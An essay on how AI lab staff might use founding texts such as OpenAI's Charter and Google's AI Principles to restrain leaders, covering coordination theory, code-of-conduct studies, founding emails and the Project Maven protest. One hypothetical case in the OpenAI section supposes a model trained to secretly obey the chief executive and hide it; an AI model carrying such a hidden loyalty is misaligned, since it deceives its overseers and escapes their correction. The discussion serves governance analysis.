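# Founding charters and mission statements as reference points for AI lab staff

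## Founding texts and how staff might use them

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have published documents stating their purpose and what they will refuse to do. In 2018, OpenAI issued a charter and Google issued its AI Principles. Anthropic wrote a public benefit purpose into the legal documents that created it. These are all founding texts, meaning documents in which a company states its purpose or standing commitments. Companies write them with investors, regulators, customers and recruits in mind. Only some of these texts have legal force.

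Employees can also use founding texts to challenge their leaders. Staff often see what leaders are doing well before outsiders can, and they have some power to slow it down because the company needs their work. Suppose an engineer at an AI company suspects its leaders of gathering too much power. The chief executive has asked her to set up a private copy of the company's strongest model, without the usage logs that the security team keeps on everyone else. Nothing in the request is plainly illegal. If she objects on moral grounds, a manager can dismiss that as her personal opinion. Her objection might carry more weight if she could point to something the company itself had written, such as its founding charter or mission statement.

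### The documents and who controls them

A certificate of incorporation is the legal document founders file with a state to create a company, and it includes the company's purpose. A mission statement describes what the company is for in a sentence or two, usually on a website. A charter or set of principles is longer and lists commitments. Staff may also cite usage policies and safety frameworks, though these are operating rules rather than founding texts. A usage policy governs what customers may do with a product. A safety framework sets out how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what protections a model needs before release.

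| Document | Who can change it, and how | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | In a Delaware company with shareholders, the board proposes an amendment, the shareholders vote, and the company files the result with the state. A nonprofit's board can usually vote the change through itself. | Shareholders, in a for-profit company; directors and the state attorney general, in a nonprofit |
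| Mission statement | Leadership, by editing a web page | Nobody, unless the same words stand in the certificate |
| Charter or principles | Leadership, by publishing a new version | Nobody outside the company, unless a contract or a legal settlement repeats the commitment |
| Usage policy | Leadership, by notice to customers | The company, against its customers |
| Safety framework | Management or the board, under whatever procedure the framework lays down | The board, and in some places a public authority |

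The right-hand column does not include employees as employees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why the certificate gives them so little. In a nonprofit, typically only the directors and the state attorney general have standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns, the intended beneficiaries have no right to sue, and judges largely defer to the directors on how to strike the balance. The engineer could write to an attorney general or try to persuade a director, but she could not sue to enforce the purpose clause herself.

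A usage policy doesn't help her much either, because it restrains customers and her problem is the chief executive. A safety framework may help more. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material changes, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. But safety frameworks mostly cover what a model might do in the wrong hands, and they were seldom written with the company's own leaders in mind.

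Founding texts with more legal weight also tend to be less precise. Lawyers draft a purpose clause broadly so that the company doesn't have to amend it every time its business changes. OpenAI's original certificate committed the nonprofit to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and a board could use the last two words to defend almost any decision about publication. More exact promises tend to appear in charters and policies, which leaders can rewrite quickly.

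### Why a written limit might work without a court

A text that no court will enforce can still matter if it changes what employees expect of one another. This argument comes from a political science paper, Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, the ruler needs the support of some groups of citizens to stay in power. If the groups resist a violation together, the ruler falls, and a ruler who foresees this will not attempt it. If one group resists alone, its revolt fails, it suffers for it, and the violation stands. Each group's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

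Citizens find it hard to solve this problem unaided. They disagree about which acts count as violations, and the ruler can share the proceeds with one group in return for its loyalty. A written limit helps with the disagreement by naming an act in advance, so that when the ruler commits it, each citizen can expect the others to see the same breach. Weingast called such a limit self-enforcing, meaning that officials respect it out of self-interest. One of his cases was England's Glorious Revolution, after which the Declaration of Rights of 1689 named particular acts that a monarch could not commit, such as suspending laws without Parliament's consent.

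The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, offered a reason for a leader to agree to be bound. Once in power, leaders are tempted to deny past supporters the rewards they owe them. Supporters know this, so a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support. A leader does better by organising supporters into a court that could bring about the leader's own downfall. The founder of an AI company who wants to hire idealistic researchers may have a similar motive for publishing a charter. However, readers of a charter usually lack the power to remove a leader that supporters have in Myerson's account.

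A small calculation shows how a text could change the engineer's decision. Suppose 100 of her colleagues have received similar orders. If she refuses and at least 40 of them also refuse, the leaders back down and she gains 2. If she refuses and fewer than 40 join her, the leaders punish her and she loses 5. If she complies, she gets 0. If *p* is her estimate of the chance that at least 40 will refuse, the expected value of refusing is 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 5, which is above zero only when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

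Her estimate of *p* is the chance that most of her colleagues see the order as a breach, multiplied by the chance that at least 40 refuse if they do. (This assumes that too few refuse if most see no breach.) Suppose the company has published the rule "No executive may use a model without the security team's logs." She is 90% sure that most of her colleagues will see the order as a breach of that rule, and she thinks there is an 85% chance that at least 40 will refuse if they do. *p* is then 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, so she refuses, with an expected gain of about 0.36.

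The company might instead have promised only to avoid undue concentrations of power. OpenAI's Charter contains a pledge of this sort, against uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Some colleagues will see a private model as an obvious breach, and others will think a chief executive is entitled to one. If she puts the chance that most see a breach at 50%, *p* falls to 42.5% and refusing leaves her about 2 worse off on average. Even if 40 refusals were certain once most colleagues saw a breach, *p* would reach only 50%, still well short of the line.

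Her colleagues face the same calculation, which makes matters worse. Seventy of them may privately believe that the order is wrong, yet all comply because none can tell how the others interpret the promise. A leader would see them comply and assume they were content.

The payoffs matter as much as the wording. If a failed refusal would also make her lose shares she has not yet received, raising the loss from 5 to 20, she needs to be 91% sure of enough support, and the clear rule no longer suffices. If a director or regulator would protect her and the loss falls to 2, she needs to be only 50% sure. These numbers are invented, and some people refuse orders without considering how many others will join them, but the larger loss is plausible. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records a sale of employee shares in February 2024 that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year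 earlier. It argues that equity of this size turns staff into a force for profit. As evidence, it cites November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and so many employees threatened to leave that he was back within days. The chapter acknowledges that its account of motives involves guesswork, but the episode shows that AI company staff can coordinate very quickly, and that they may do so on a leader's behalf. In Weingast's terms, this looks much like the ruler who shares the proceeds.

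### What research on codes of conduct has found

The coordination argument depends on people reading a text, remembering it and acting on it. Most evidence on whether they do comes from research on corporate codes of conduct. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz's *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008) reviewed 79 empirical studies of such codes, defined broadly to include anything from detailed rules to a firm's mission. Of these studies, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm.

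Much of the spread in results comes from the researchers' methods. Some 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. Only four studies used anything like objective data on conduct. One compared 485 American manufacturers and found a slight but not significant association between having a code and how often federal agencies took civil action against them. Another followed Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, where damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after a new code came in, but a before-and-after comparison at a single company cannot rule out other causes. Later studies have tended to be more favourable to codes, though they also rely heavily on surveys.

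One older experiment in the review is unusually close to the engineer's situation because the wrongdoer is the boss. Ford and colleagues (1982) asked participants to imagine that a superior had made a large error in a report, which made a break-even project appear substantially profitable. The superior wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Half were told that the company's code had no provision for such a case, and half that it granted amnesty to an employee who told the truth higher up. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes do not really work. Kaptein and Schwartz objected that the experiment had shown only that a manager has more influence than a code. Their objection is fair as a point about codes in general, but it is discouraging for someone who hopes to use a text against a manager.

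Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of 2,390 American workers at organisations with more than 200 employees. He asked what misconduct they had seen in the past year, whether their employer had a code, and how managers treated it. Having a code correlated only weakly with observed misconduct (−0.15). The correlation was stronger (−0.52) for how well local managers embedded the code, for instance by being good role models and responding properly to bad behaviour. In the published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), the full set of factors explained 32% of observed misconduct, and a code alone explained very little. Cause may run in both directions, since people who have watched colleagues cheat will probably think less of their managers. Still, if codes work chiefly through managers, they should be least effective where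 the managers are the problem.

Experiments that give people a text and measure its effect are even more discouraging. *Is Less More?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 1,235 employees of an international technology company. The researchers randomly gave them a 19-page anti-bribery policy, a 4-page version, a one-page illustrated summary or nothing, then tested their knowledge of the rules and had them play a bribery game for real stakes. No version improved either knowledge or conduct, but the employees' sense of what was normal predicted both. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a similar result with 63 software students and 105 professional developers. About half saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional body, before answering 11 hypothetical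 dilemmas. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest.

These null results support the coordination argument's premise that people act on what they think others accept, but they also suggest that reading a document in private does little to shift that belief. Employees in the bribery experiment learned nothing about whether their colleagues had read the same page or would stand by it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), which reports experiments with 14,034 people, treats social expectations as one of four sources of rule-following, along with respect for rules as such, incentives and concern for others. A text that everyone at a company debates openly might influence expectations in a way that an emailed policy does not, but none of these experiments tested that.

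The evidence on precision supports the argument more clearly. *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) found across five studies that specific rules moved people towards ethical choices more strongly than general ones, because specific rules left less room for rationalising. *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023) reported experiments with 3,226 American workers recruited online. Ambiguity about whether a rule applied substantially reduced compliance. It also made people disapprove less of others who bent the rule, which may matter more to the engineer. A vague promise is easier for a leader to evade, and it also softens the reaction of the colleagues whose support the engineer needs. In the same experiments, seeing someone break a rule lowered compliance, but seeing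 someone keep it did not raise compliance.

A text's style and who endorses it also have some influence. Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Company's Code of Conduct Encouraging … Misconduct?* describes work by Maryam Kouchaki in which 40% of participants inflated their performance after reading a code in warm, communal language, against 14% after a formal code and 25% with no code. This is a little worrying because founding texts lean heavily on "we" and shared purpose, although the misconduct was petty cheating. *Effective, but not all the time* (2021) tested how people said they would behave. A code worked better when the executive board had signed it, and whether its tone was positive or negative made no difference. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, found that telling gig workers about an employer's values or ethics code reduced misconduct, but that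 also telling them the employer was monitoring them largely cancelled the benefit.

Nearly all of this research is about whether staff obey rules their leaders wrote. The engineer wants to apply such rules to the leaders themselves, and there is very little research on that.

### When an employer abandons its cause

Staff who joined a company because of its mission may react differently from the average employee in a bribery study. *Violations of Principle* (2003), a theoretical paper by Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson, examines such people in terms of the psychological contract, which is an employee's beliefs about what worker and employer owe each other. Earlier researchers had written that an employer might owe material rewards, such as pay, and social ones, such as support and belonging. Thompson and Bunderson added support for a cause. On their account, an employee who is paid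 and treated well can still feel that the employer has broken the contract by failing the cause, and money may do little to repair that breach.

If they are right, a mission statement matters long before any dispute, because it attracts recruits who will hold the company to it and records what the company led them to expect. The theory is less definite about what these employees will do when the company changes course. Those who feel betrayed may protest, but they may also resign, which removes people who would likely have refused to go along. Direct evidence is thin. Guo, Libby and Xiong (2026), in *Employee Reactions to Company Policy Change*, have registered an experiment on how the direction of a change in sustainability policy and the manager's justification for it affect employees' honesty and intention to leave, but the registration gives no results. It is also hard to know how committed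 staff remain to the mission once their shares are worth millions.

### Five tests for a founding text

Whether a particular text could serve the engineer depends on five things.

1. **Do staff know it?** She has to be confident that her colleagues have read the text and that they know she has. Managers' use of it in hiring or pay reviews is better evidence of this than a link on the company's website.

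2. **Is it specific?** It should name an act that an ordinary employee could recognise, such as using a model without logs, and not only a quality such as fairness or responsibility.

3. **Is it hard to change?** If leaders can reword a commitment shortly before they break it, she loses it when she needs it. A shareholder vote or an outsider's consent gives real protection. Even a rule that the company must announce every revision gives some.

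4. **Do most people read it the same way?** Specific words can still divide a workforce if leaders promote a convenient interpretation early. Past cases help. In the software study by McNamara and colleagues, none of the students who brought up Volkswagen's emissions scandal were willing to write software that cheats a test, though the code itself had changed nobody's answers.

5. **Is there someone behind it who can act?** A director, a court or an attorney general with authority over the commitment lowers the price of a failed refusal. Such a person may also be able to stop the leaders when fewer than 40 colleagues are willing to try.

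## The OpenAI Charter of 2018 and its pledge on concentrated power

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. It is fewer than 500 words long and includes a pledge that the engineer in the earlier example might cite, to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The pledge came after OpenAI's founders had spent part of the previous year arguing about which of them would control the company.

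### From a dispute over control to a published text

The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. They worried that Google, which owned the rival lab DeepMind, would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most work. Their first idea for a safeguard was a rule that the board had to consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave about $38 million in the early years, that the bylaws would include this rule and researchers' employment contracts would mention it. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a reply to a lawsuit by Musk, reproduces this email and many others.

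By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing. That meant creating a for-profit company and deciding who would run it. Musk wanted most of the shares, the job of chief executive and a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control". He added that this would "change quickly", and that his influence would fall to 25% as the board grew to 16 members.

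On 20 September 2017 two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, replied in an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They said that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they doubted he would give up that control. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and so thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could "become a dictator" if he chose to. They objected to the structure whatever Musk's intentions were. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

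Parts of the email apply to employees as much as to founders. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not pushed on the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough. They also rejected Musk's view that their greatest power was their ability to leave, arguing that a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. If they were right, staff who want to restrain a leader have more leverage early in a company's life than they do later.

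Musk broke off the talks within ten minutes and left the board the following February. His lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, came to trial in spring 2026. The judge later dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. Altman also testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days and, when asked what would happen to that control if he died, suggested passing it to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). As a defendant, Altman had good reason to make Musk look power-hungry, so the 2017 emails, which the founders wrote years before the lawsuit, are better evidence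 of what they feared.

Some of the Charter's language first appears in an email that Brockman sent Musk in January 2018. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote, and listed ways to keep it. OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest). It should also refuse to join "a down-to-the-wire race". Brockman mentioned that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing recruits, so he had much the same motive as Myerson's ruler, who accepts limits to attract supporters.

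The Charter kept the duty to humanity and the worry about a race, but not the aim of remaining a nonprofit. It also called the duty to humanity "primary", which left room for other duties. The change was probably deliberate. A March 2018 note in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages disclosed in the litigation, shows that Altman was already planning to offer large companies a return capped at 50 times their investment.

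Staff had some say in this period. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering raising money by selling a digital token to the public. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns, and that he would consult everyone because it was "really important we get buy-in". By late March OpenAI had dropped the idea. Musk had also refused to support it, so it is hard to know how much the staff's objections counted.

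Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April, with the pledge on concentrated power already in its final wording. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. On 18 April Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, presented the finished text to a congressional committee. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) described it as a document that "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" and urged other companies to make public commitments too. An employee who cites the Charter can therefore point out that OpenAI told lawmakers it followed the document. Within a year, the company was also writing the Charter into staff agreements.

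### The four parts

The OpenAI Charter opens with the company's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the draft of 2 April, the definition ended with "creative work", so a system that could write and design but not run a warehouse might have counted as AGI under the draft but not under the final version. The definition does not specify who decides when a system has met it. OpenAI says it will try to build AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so.

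Four groups of principles follow. "Broadly distributed benefits" contains the power pledge, the duty to humanity and a promise to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. "Long-term safety" covers safety research and a promise to stop competing with a responsible rival that comes close to AGI first. In "Technical leadership", OpenAI commits to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because it believes safety advocacy alone would not be enough. "Cooperative orientation" covers working with other institutions and publishing research, though OpenAI expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

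These principles can conflict, and the Charter has no procedure for resolving such conflicts. A manager who wants to train a larger model or take government money can cite technical leadership, while an employee who objects can cite the pledge on concentrated power. The Charter ranks the duty to humanity above other duties, but both will say they are serving it.

### The power pledge, phrase by phrase

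In the pledge, a single sentence, OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit and to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI" that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

The first half of the pledge would cover influence from many sources, including OpenAI's own AGI, a stake in another company's, or a role in writing government rules. However, it has no effect until OpenAI has some influence over how AGI is deployed, and engineers often reserve "deployment" for releasing a model to users. A leader could therefore argue that a model running only inside the company has not been deployed.

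The natural reading of the second half is that OpenAI has been committed since April 2018 not to help concentrate power, whatever models it had. A leader might also try to apply the first half's limits here, by reading the whole sentence as a promise about how OpenAI will use its influence over AGI. That reading is weak because the second half mentions "AI or AGI", and there was no reason to include ordinary AI if the promise was meant to begin only with AGI.

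"Avoid" is softer than "never" because it leaves room for exceptions. "Enabling" fits customers best, since selling someone a tool enables what they do with it. The word also fits leaders fairly well, since an engineer who builds a private model for the chief executive enables the chief executive's use of it. Applying it to OpenAI as a whole is more of a stretch, because people seldom speak of enabling themselves. The pledge also covers only "uses", although someone who holds the sole copy of a powerful model has gained power before using it.

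OpenAI's later statements support a broad reading of the pledge. In March 2024, OpenAI said it had turned Musk down because it was "against the mission for any individual to have absolute control over OpenAI". Altman said in 2020 that an AGI company might capture nearly all future value, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from former OpenAI employees, lawyers and others, quotes Altman's remark. Neither statement mentions the pledge, and OpenAI made the first while Musk was suing it. Still, OpenAI's leaders would find it awkward to argue that the mission forbids Musk from controlling the company but allows one of them to.

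Most disputes about the pledge would be over the meaning of "unduly". The word implies that some concentration of power is acceptable, which OpenAI had to allow because it hoped to lead its field, but the Charter gives no baseline for judging how much is undue. Suppose OpenAI sold a government a system for reading every citizen's messages. The government would have much more power than it had the day before, but almost no more than if a rival had sold it the same system a month later. A leading company can make that argument about nearly any sale. The sale is acceptable wherever such surveillance is legal if the baseline is the law, but probably not if the baseline is what citizens would agree to if they knew about it.

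The Charter also doesn't specify who decides how its commitments apply. Under Altman's 2015 plan, the board would have ruled on dangerous releases. The Charter's commitments all begin with "we", which could mean the board, the executives or everyone who works at OpenAI, but in practice the executives decide unless someone stops them.

### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI finds training data that teaches the company's main model to obey the chief executive over everyone else and to hide this. The pledge comes close to settling this case. The model already exists, so nobody needs to argue about AGI, and whoever prepared the data was enabling someone to use it. One person would gain hidden control of a system that the whole company relies on, which is very close to what Sutskever and Brockman objected to in 2017. The promise to minimise conflicts of interest also counts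 against the arrangement, and it is hard to defend as due because the people who could have approved it don't know it exists.

Two honest employees might still disagree about some cases. One could believe that the chief executive needs an emergency override in case somebody hijacks the model, and that keeping the override secret protects it from thieves. The other would answer that the board could hold it, or at least know about it. A rule against hidden instructions would settle the disagreement, but the Charter has none. The larger problem is that very few people are likely to find the data, and no wording would solve that.

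The second case is a contract that gives one government's security service sole access to OpenAI's best model. The pledge clearly applies, because OpenAI would be supplying an already powerful customer, but it is much less clear whether the contract breaches it. One employee might think the contract gives a democratic state, answerable to courts and a legislature, a valuable tool before a dictatorship gets it, while another might object that it lets a secretive agency watch the judges and legislators who are supposed to check it.

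The history partly supports the first employee. In July 2017, after Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman replied with a path for OpenAI that went from a nonprofit to a for-profit and then, at some unknown date, to a "Government project". *Not for Private Gain*, which sought to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, accepted that the nonprofit might one day benefit humanity by handing AGI to a governmental body. So Brockman and some of OpenAI's sternest critics did not regard state control as undue in itself. The second employee could reply that a public project is very different from a private contract with a security service, and that sole access is hard to reconcile with "the benefit of all". Most of their colleagues would probably want to know whether the agency could use the model on its own citizens, who would audit it, and when the exclusive access would end,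 none of which the pledge addresses.

In the third case, OpenAI finishes its strongest model and keeps it for its own use for six months. The pledge is almost no help in judging this. If "enabling uses" excludes the company's own uses, the pledge doesn't apply. If it does apply, the delay might be sensible caution, since OpenAI says in the Charter that it expects safety and security concerns to limit what it shares. But if staff used the model during the delay and it doubled the speed of their research, they would do a year's work in those six months, and they could use the result to get further ahead in the next six.

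An employee worried about this could quote Altman, who wrote in 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring" (Euronews, 2026). A colleague could reply that OpenAI was testing the model and didn't want to hoard it. The two might agree if they knew how people were using the model and whether the board had approved the delay, but the Charter doesn't entitle them to that information.

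By the rough numbers in the earlier calculation, refusing is worthwhile for the engineer only if she is at least 84% sure that most of her colleagues will see a breach. She might be that confident about the secret training if she could show people the data. She would have little reason to be that confident about the contract, and even less about the delay.

### The stop-and-assist clause

The Charter's most specific promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a trigger. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, pushed for a clause of this kind, according to Tech Brew's summary of a report on his notes.

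The stop-and-assist clause establishes that OpenAI's purpose is not to build AGI first. Not for Private Gain interprets it that way and quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If a leader tells staff that the company must beat a careful rival no matter what, staff can show that the Charter commits it to the opposite. The clause's numerical trigger also helps, because staff can ask leaders what chance they give each rival of building AGI and compare the answer with the trigger. They can't make a similar comparison for the pledge on undue concentration of power, which has no number attached.

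The trigger leaves room for judgment, though. The Charter says only that a typical condition "might be" this one, and it leaves the specifics to an agreement with each project. The condition also depends on an estimate of the chance of success. If three well-informed people put a rival's chance at 60%, 50% and 35%, only the first estimate is better than even, and OpenAI's executives can choose which to believe. Their choice depends partly on what they count as AGI. They might also judge that OpenAI is closer to AGI than the rival, in which case the clause doesn't apply.

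Whether a project is "value-aligned" is even harder to judge. In January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", which made Google's DeepMind the obvious candidate to build AGI first. But the "Honest Thoughts" email shows that Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all feared that DeepMind's head could create a dictatorship. If they still thought so in April, they would not have called DeepMind value-aligned, and the clause would not have applied to the project most likely to trigger it. People who run a company tend to think poorly of their rivals' values, so a clause that leaves this judgment to them may never take effect.

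The drafters also did not explain what assisting involves. OpenAI might send its researchers, lend its computers or close down. A draft announcement from March 2019, in *OpenAI Email Archives*, describes OpenAI as "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if its investors got nothing. That is a real sacrifice, but a merger needs the other side's consent, and OpenAI said only that it was willing to merge, not that it was committed to doing so. OpenAI kept the clause through its 2025 restructuring, according to a table by Not for Private Gain. Euronews reported that OpenAI left it out of the principles it issued in 2026.

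### Broad and specific wording

The best argument for a broad pledge is that drafters can't foresee what they will need to forbid. When Clark described OpenAI's work to Congress in 2018, one of his main examples was a system that played the video game *Dota 2*. Nobody at OpenAI then was likely to think of banning private copies of a model without usage logs. Altman's narrower 2015 plan required the board's consent before a dangerous release, so it would not have covered a model that the company kept for itself. It would also have done little about a secretly loyal model, because the directors would have approved the release without knowing about its loyalty. People can also argue that a precise rule allows anything it doesn't mention.

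Constitutions use broad language for the same reason. The US Constitution has forbidden "unreasonable searches" since 1791, and courts now apply those words to mobile phones. But American judges are independent of the police whose searches they review, and they publish their decisions, so over time people learn what "unreasonable" covers. OpenAI's Charter has no court or published decisions, and the leaders it is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves.

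The main argument against broad wording is that leaders can nearly always find a reading that suits them. TNW (2020), summarising an investigation by the journalist Karen Hao, compared the Charter to a religious text that people can twist "to fit a new narrative", which in OpenAI's case was the need for revenue. This is a commentator's judgment, given without an example, but the Musk lawsuit provides one. OpenAI wrote that a for-profit was the next step "to advance the mission" and that giving Musk control would have been "contrary to the mission", while Musk's lawyers argued that the for-profit had betrayed that same mission. Altman, Brockman and Musk were all there at the founding, yet each side claimed to be faithful to the mission. Staff who joined years later are unlikely to agree more easily. Vague wording may also make them more forgiving of a breach, as it did in the experiments by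 Molleman and colleagues.

Broad wording is therefore a better choice when someone independent interprets it. Otherwise, it mostly favours whoever is in charge. OpenAI could have kept most of the flexibility and given its staff clearer guidance by adding a few examples of a breach, such as a model that secretly favours an individual, and naming a body to rule on new cases. The charter does something similar for the stop-and-assist clause by describing a typical trigger, but it gives no examples for the power pledge.

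## Google's AI Principles, from the 2018 staff protest to the 2025 rewrite

In June 2018, two months after OpenAI published its Charter, Google published AI Principles containing some of the specific commitments that the Charter lacks. They listed four kinds of AI that the company would not build, a rule that lasted less than seven years. This is a rare case of staff pressure producing a rule, since thousands of employees had protested against a military contract that spring and demanded a written policy.

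### The protest against Project Maven

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The news site Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018, and employees circulated a protest letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. More than 3,000 had signed by April, according to Fortune (2018). About 4,000 eventually signed, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

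The signers appealed to a motto that everyone at Google knew, "Don't Be Evil". They wrote that this motto, the company's history and its reach into billions of lives "set it apart", as Common Dreams (2018) reported. The motto was good for rallying colleagues but too vague to settle whether labelling objects in drone footage is evil. The signers also wanted a more precise commitment, and IT-Online (2018) reproduced their demand that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

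Managers defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a company-wide meeting, and the company described the work as "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. A spokesman said that most people had signed before Google could explain. About a dozen employees then resigned, by Gizmodo's count. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at "dozens", but Gizmodo had broken the story and later accounts agree with its figure. On 18 May, during the dispute, Google removed prominent references to "Don't be evil" from its code of conduct, as The Verge Today noted, in favour of "Do the right thing", which is no more specific.

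On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that new ethical principles would follow within a week, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Her explanation suggests that the decision owed most to the signatures and bad publicity, and rather little to the motto. The concession was also fairly cheap, as The Next Web put the contract's value at a few million dollars. The Pentagon carried on with Palantir, a defence software company, in Google's place.

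### Four things Google would not build

Google published the Principles on 7 June. They began with seven broad objectives, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", the company then promised not to design or deploy:

1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
2. weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
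3. surveillance technologies that break "internationally accepted norms"
4. technologies with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of human rights or international law

Google called the Principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. They were more concrete than its mission to organise the world's information and make it "universally accessible and useful". A manager could have defended Maven under that mission, since sorting drone footage is a way of organising information. The second item of the list clearly ruled out missile guidance software, so an engineer ordered to write some could have cited it and expected nearly all her colleagues to agree.

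The list was less helpful in less clear cases, such as Maven. Software that picks out vehicles for a human analyst might "directly facilitate" injury, or it might only inform someone who decides later whether to fire. To apply the third item, staff had to know which surveillance norms were internationally accepted, and Google named none. The first item had an exception almost as broad as the rule. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Kelleher's headline called the list a "vague pledge", which is a fair description of the first and third items but less so of the second.

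The staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology but got something narrower. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "design or deploy" covered what Google did with AI, but much less clearly what an army did with ordinary cloud services bought from Google. None of the four items dealt with who controls a powerful system, so if the engineer in the earlier example had worked at Google and the chief executive had asked her for a private copy of its best model, she would have had nothing in the list to cite.

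### How staff and managers used the list

The best evidence that the list affected a business decision came within months, in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes a spokesperson saying the company "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI Principles. But the spokesperson also said that Google lacked some of the necessary security clearances, so it might have lost the contract anyway. Google had become more willing to do military work by December 2022, when it took a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract, worth $9 billion, with the list still in place.

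In August 2018, staff learned from press reports about Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China and later abandoned. They responded with another letter. Rushkoff (2018) praised it in *Dear Google Employees* for demanding the information that employees need to know what they are building. The signers argued that the Principles alone were not enough, because Google had pursued Dragonfly in secret while the Principles were in force. The argument applies to any founding text, since employees can't hold leaders to a rule when they don't know what the leaders are doing.

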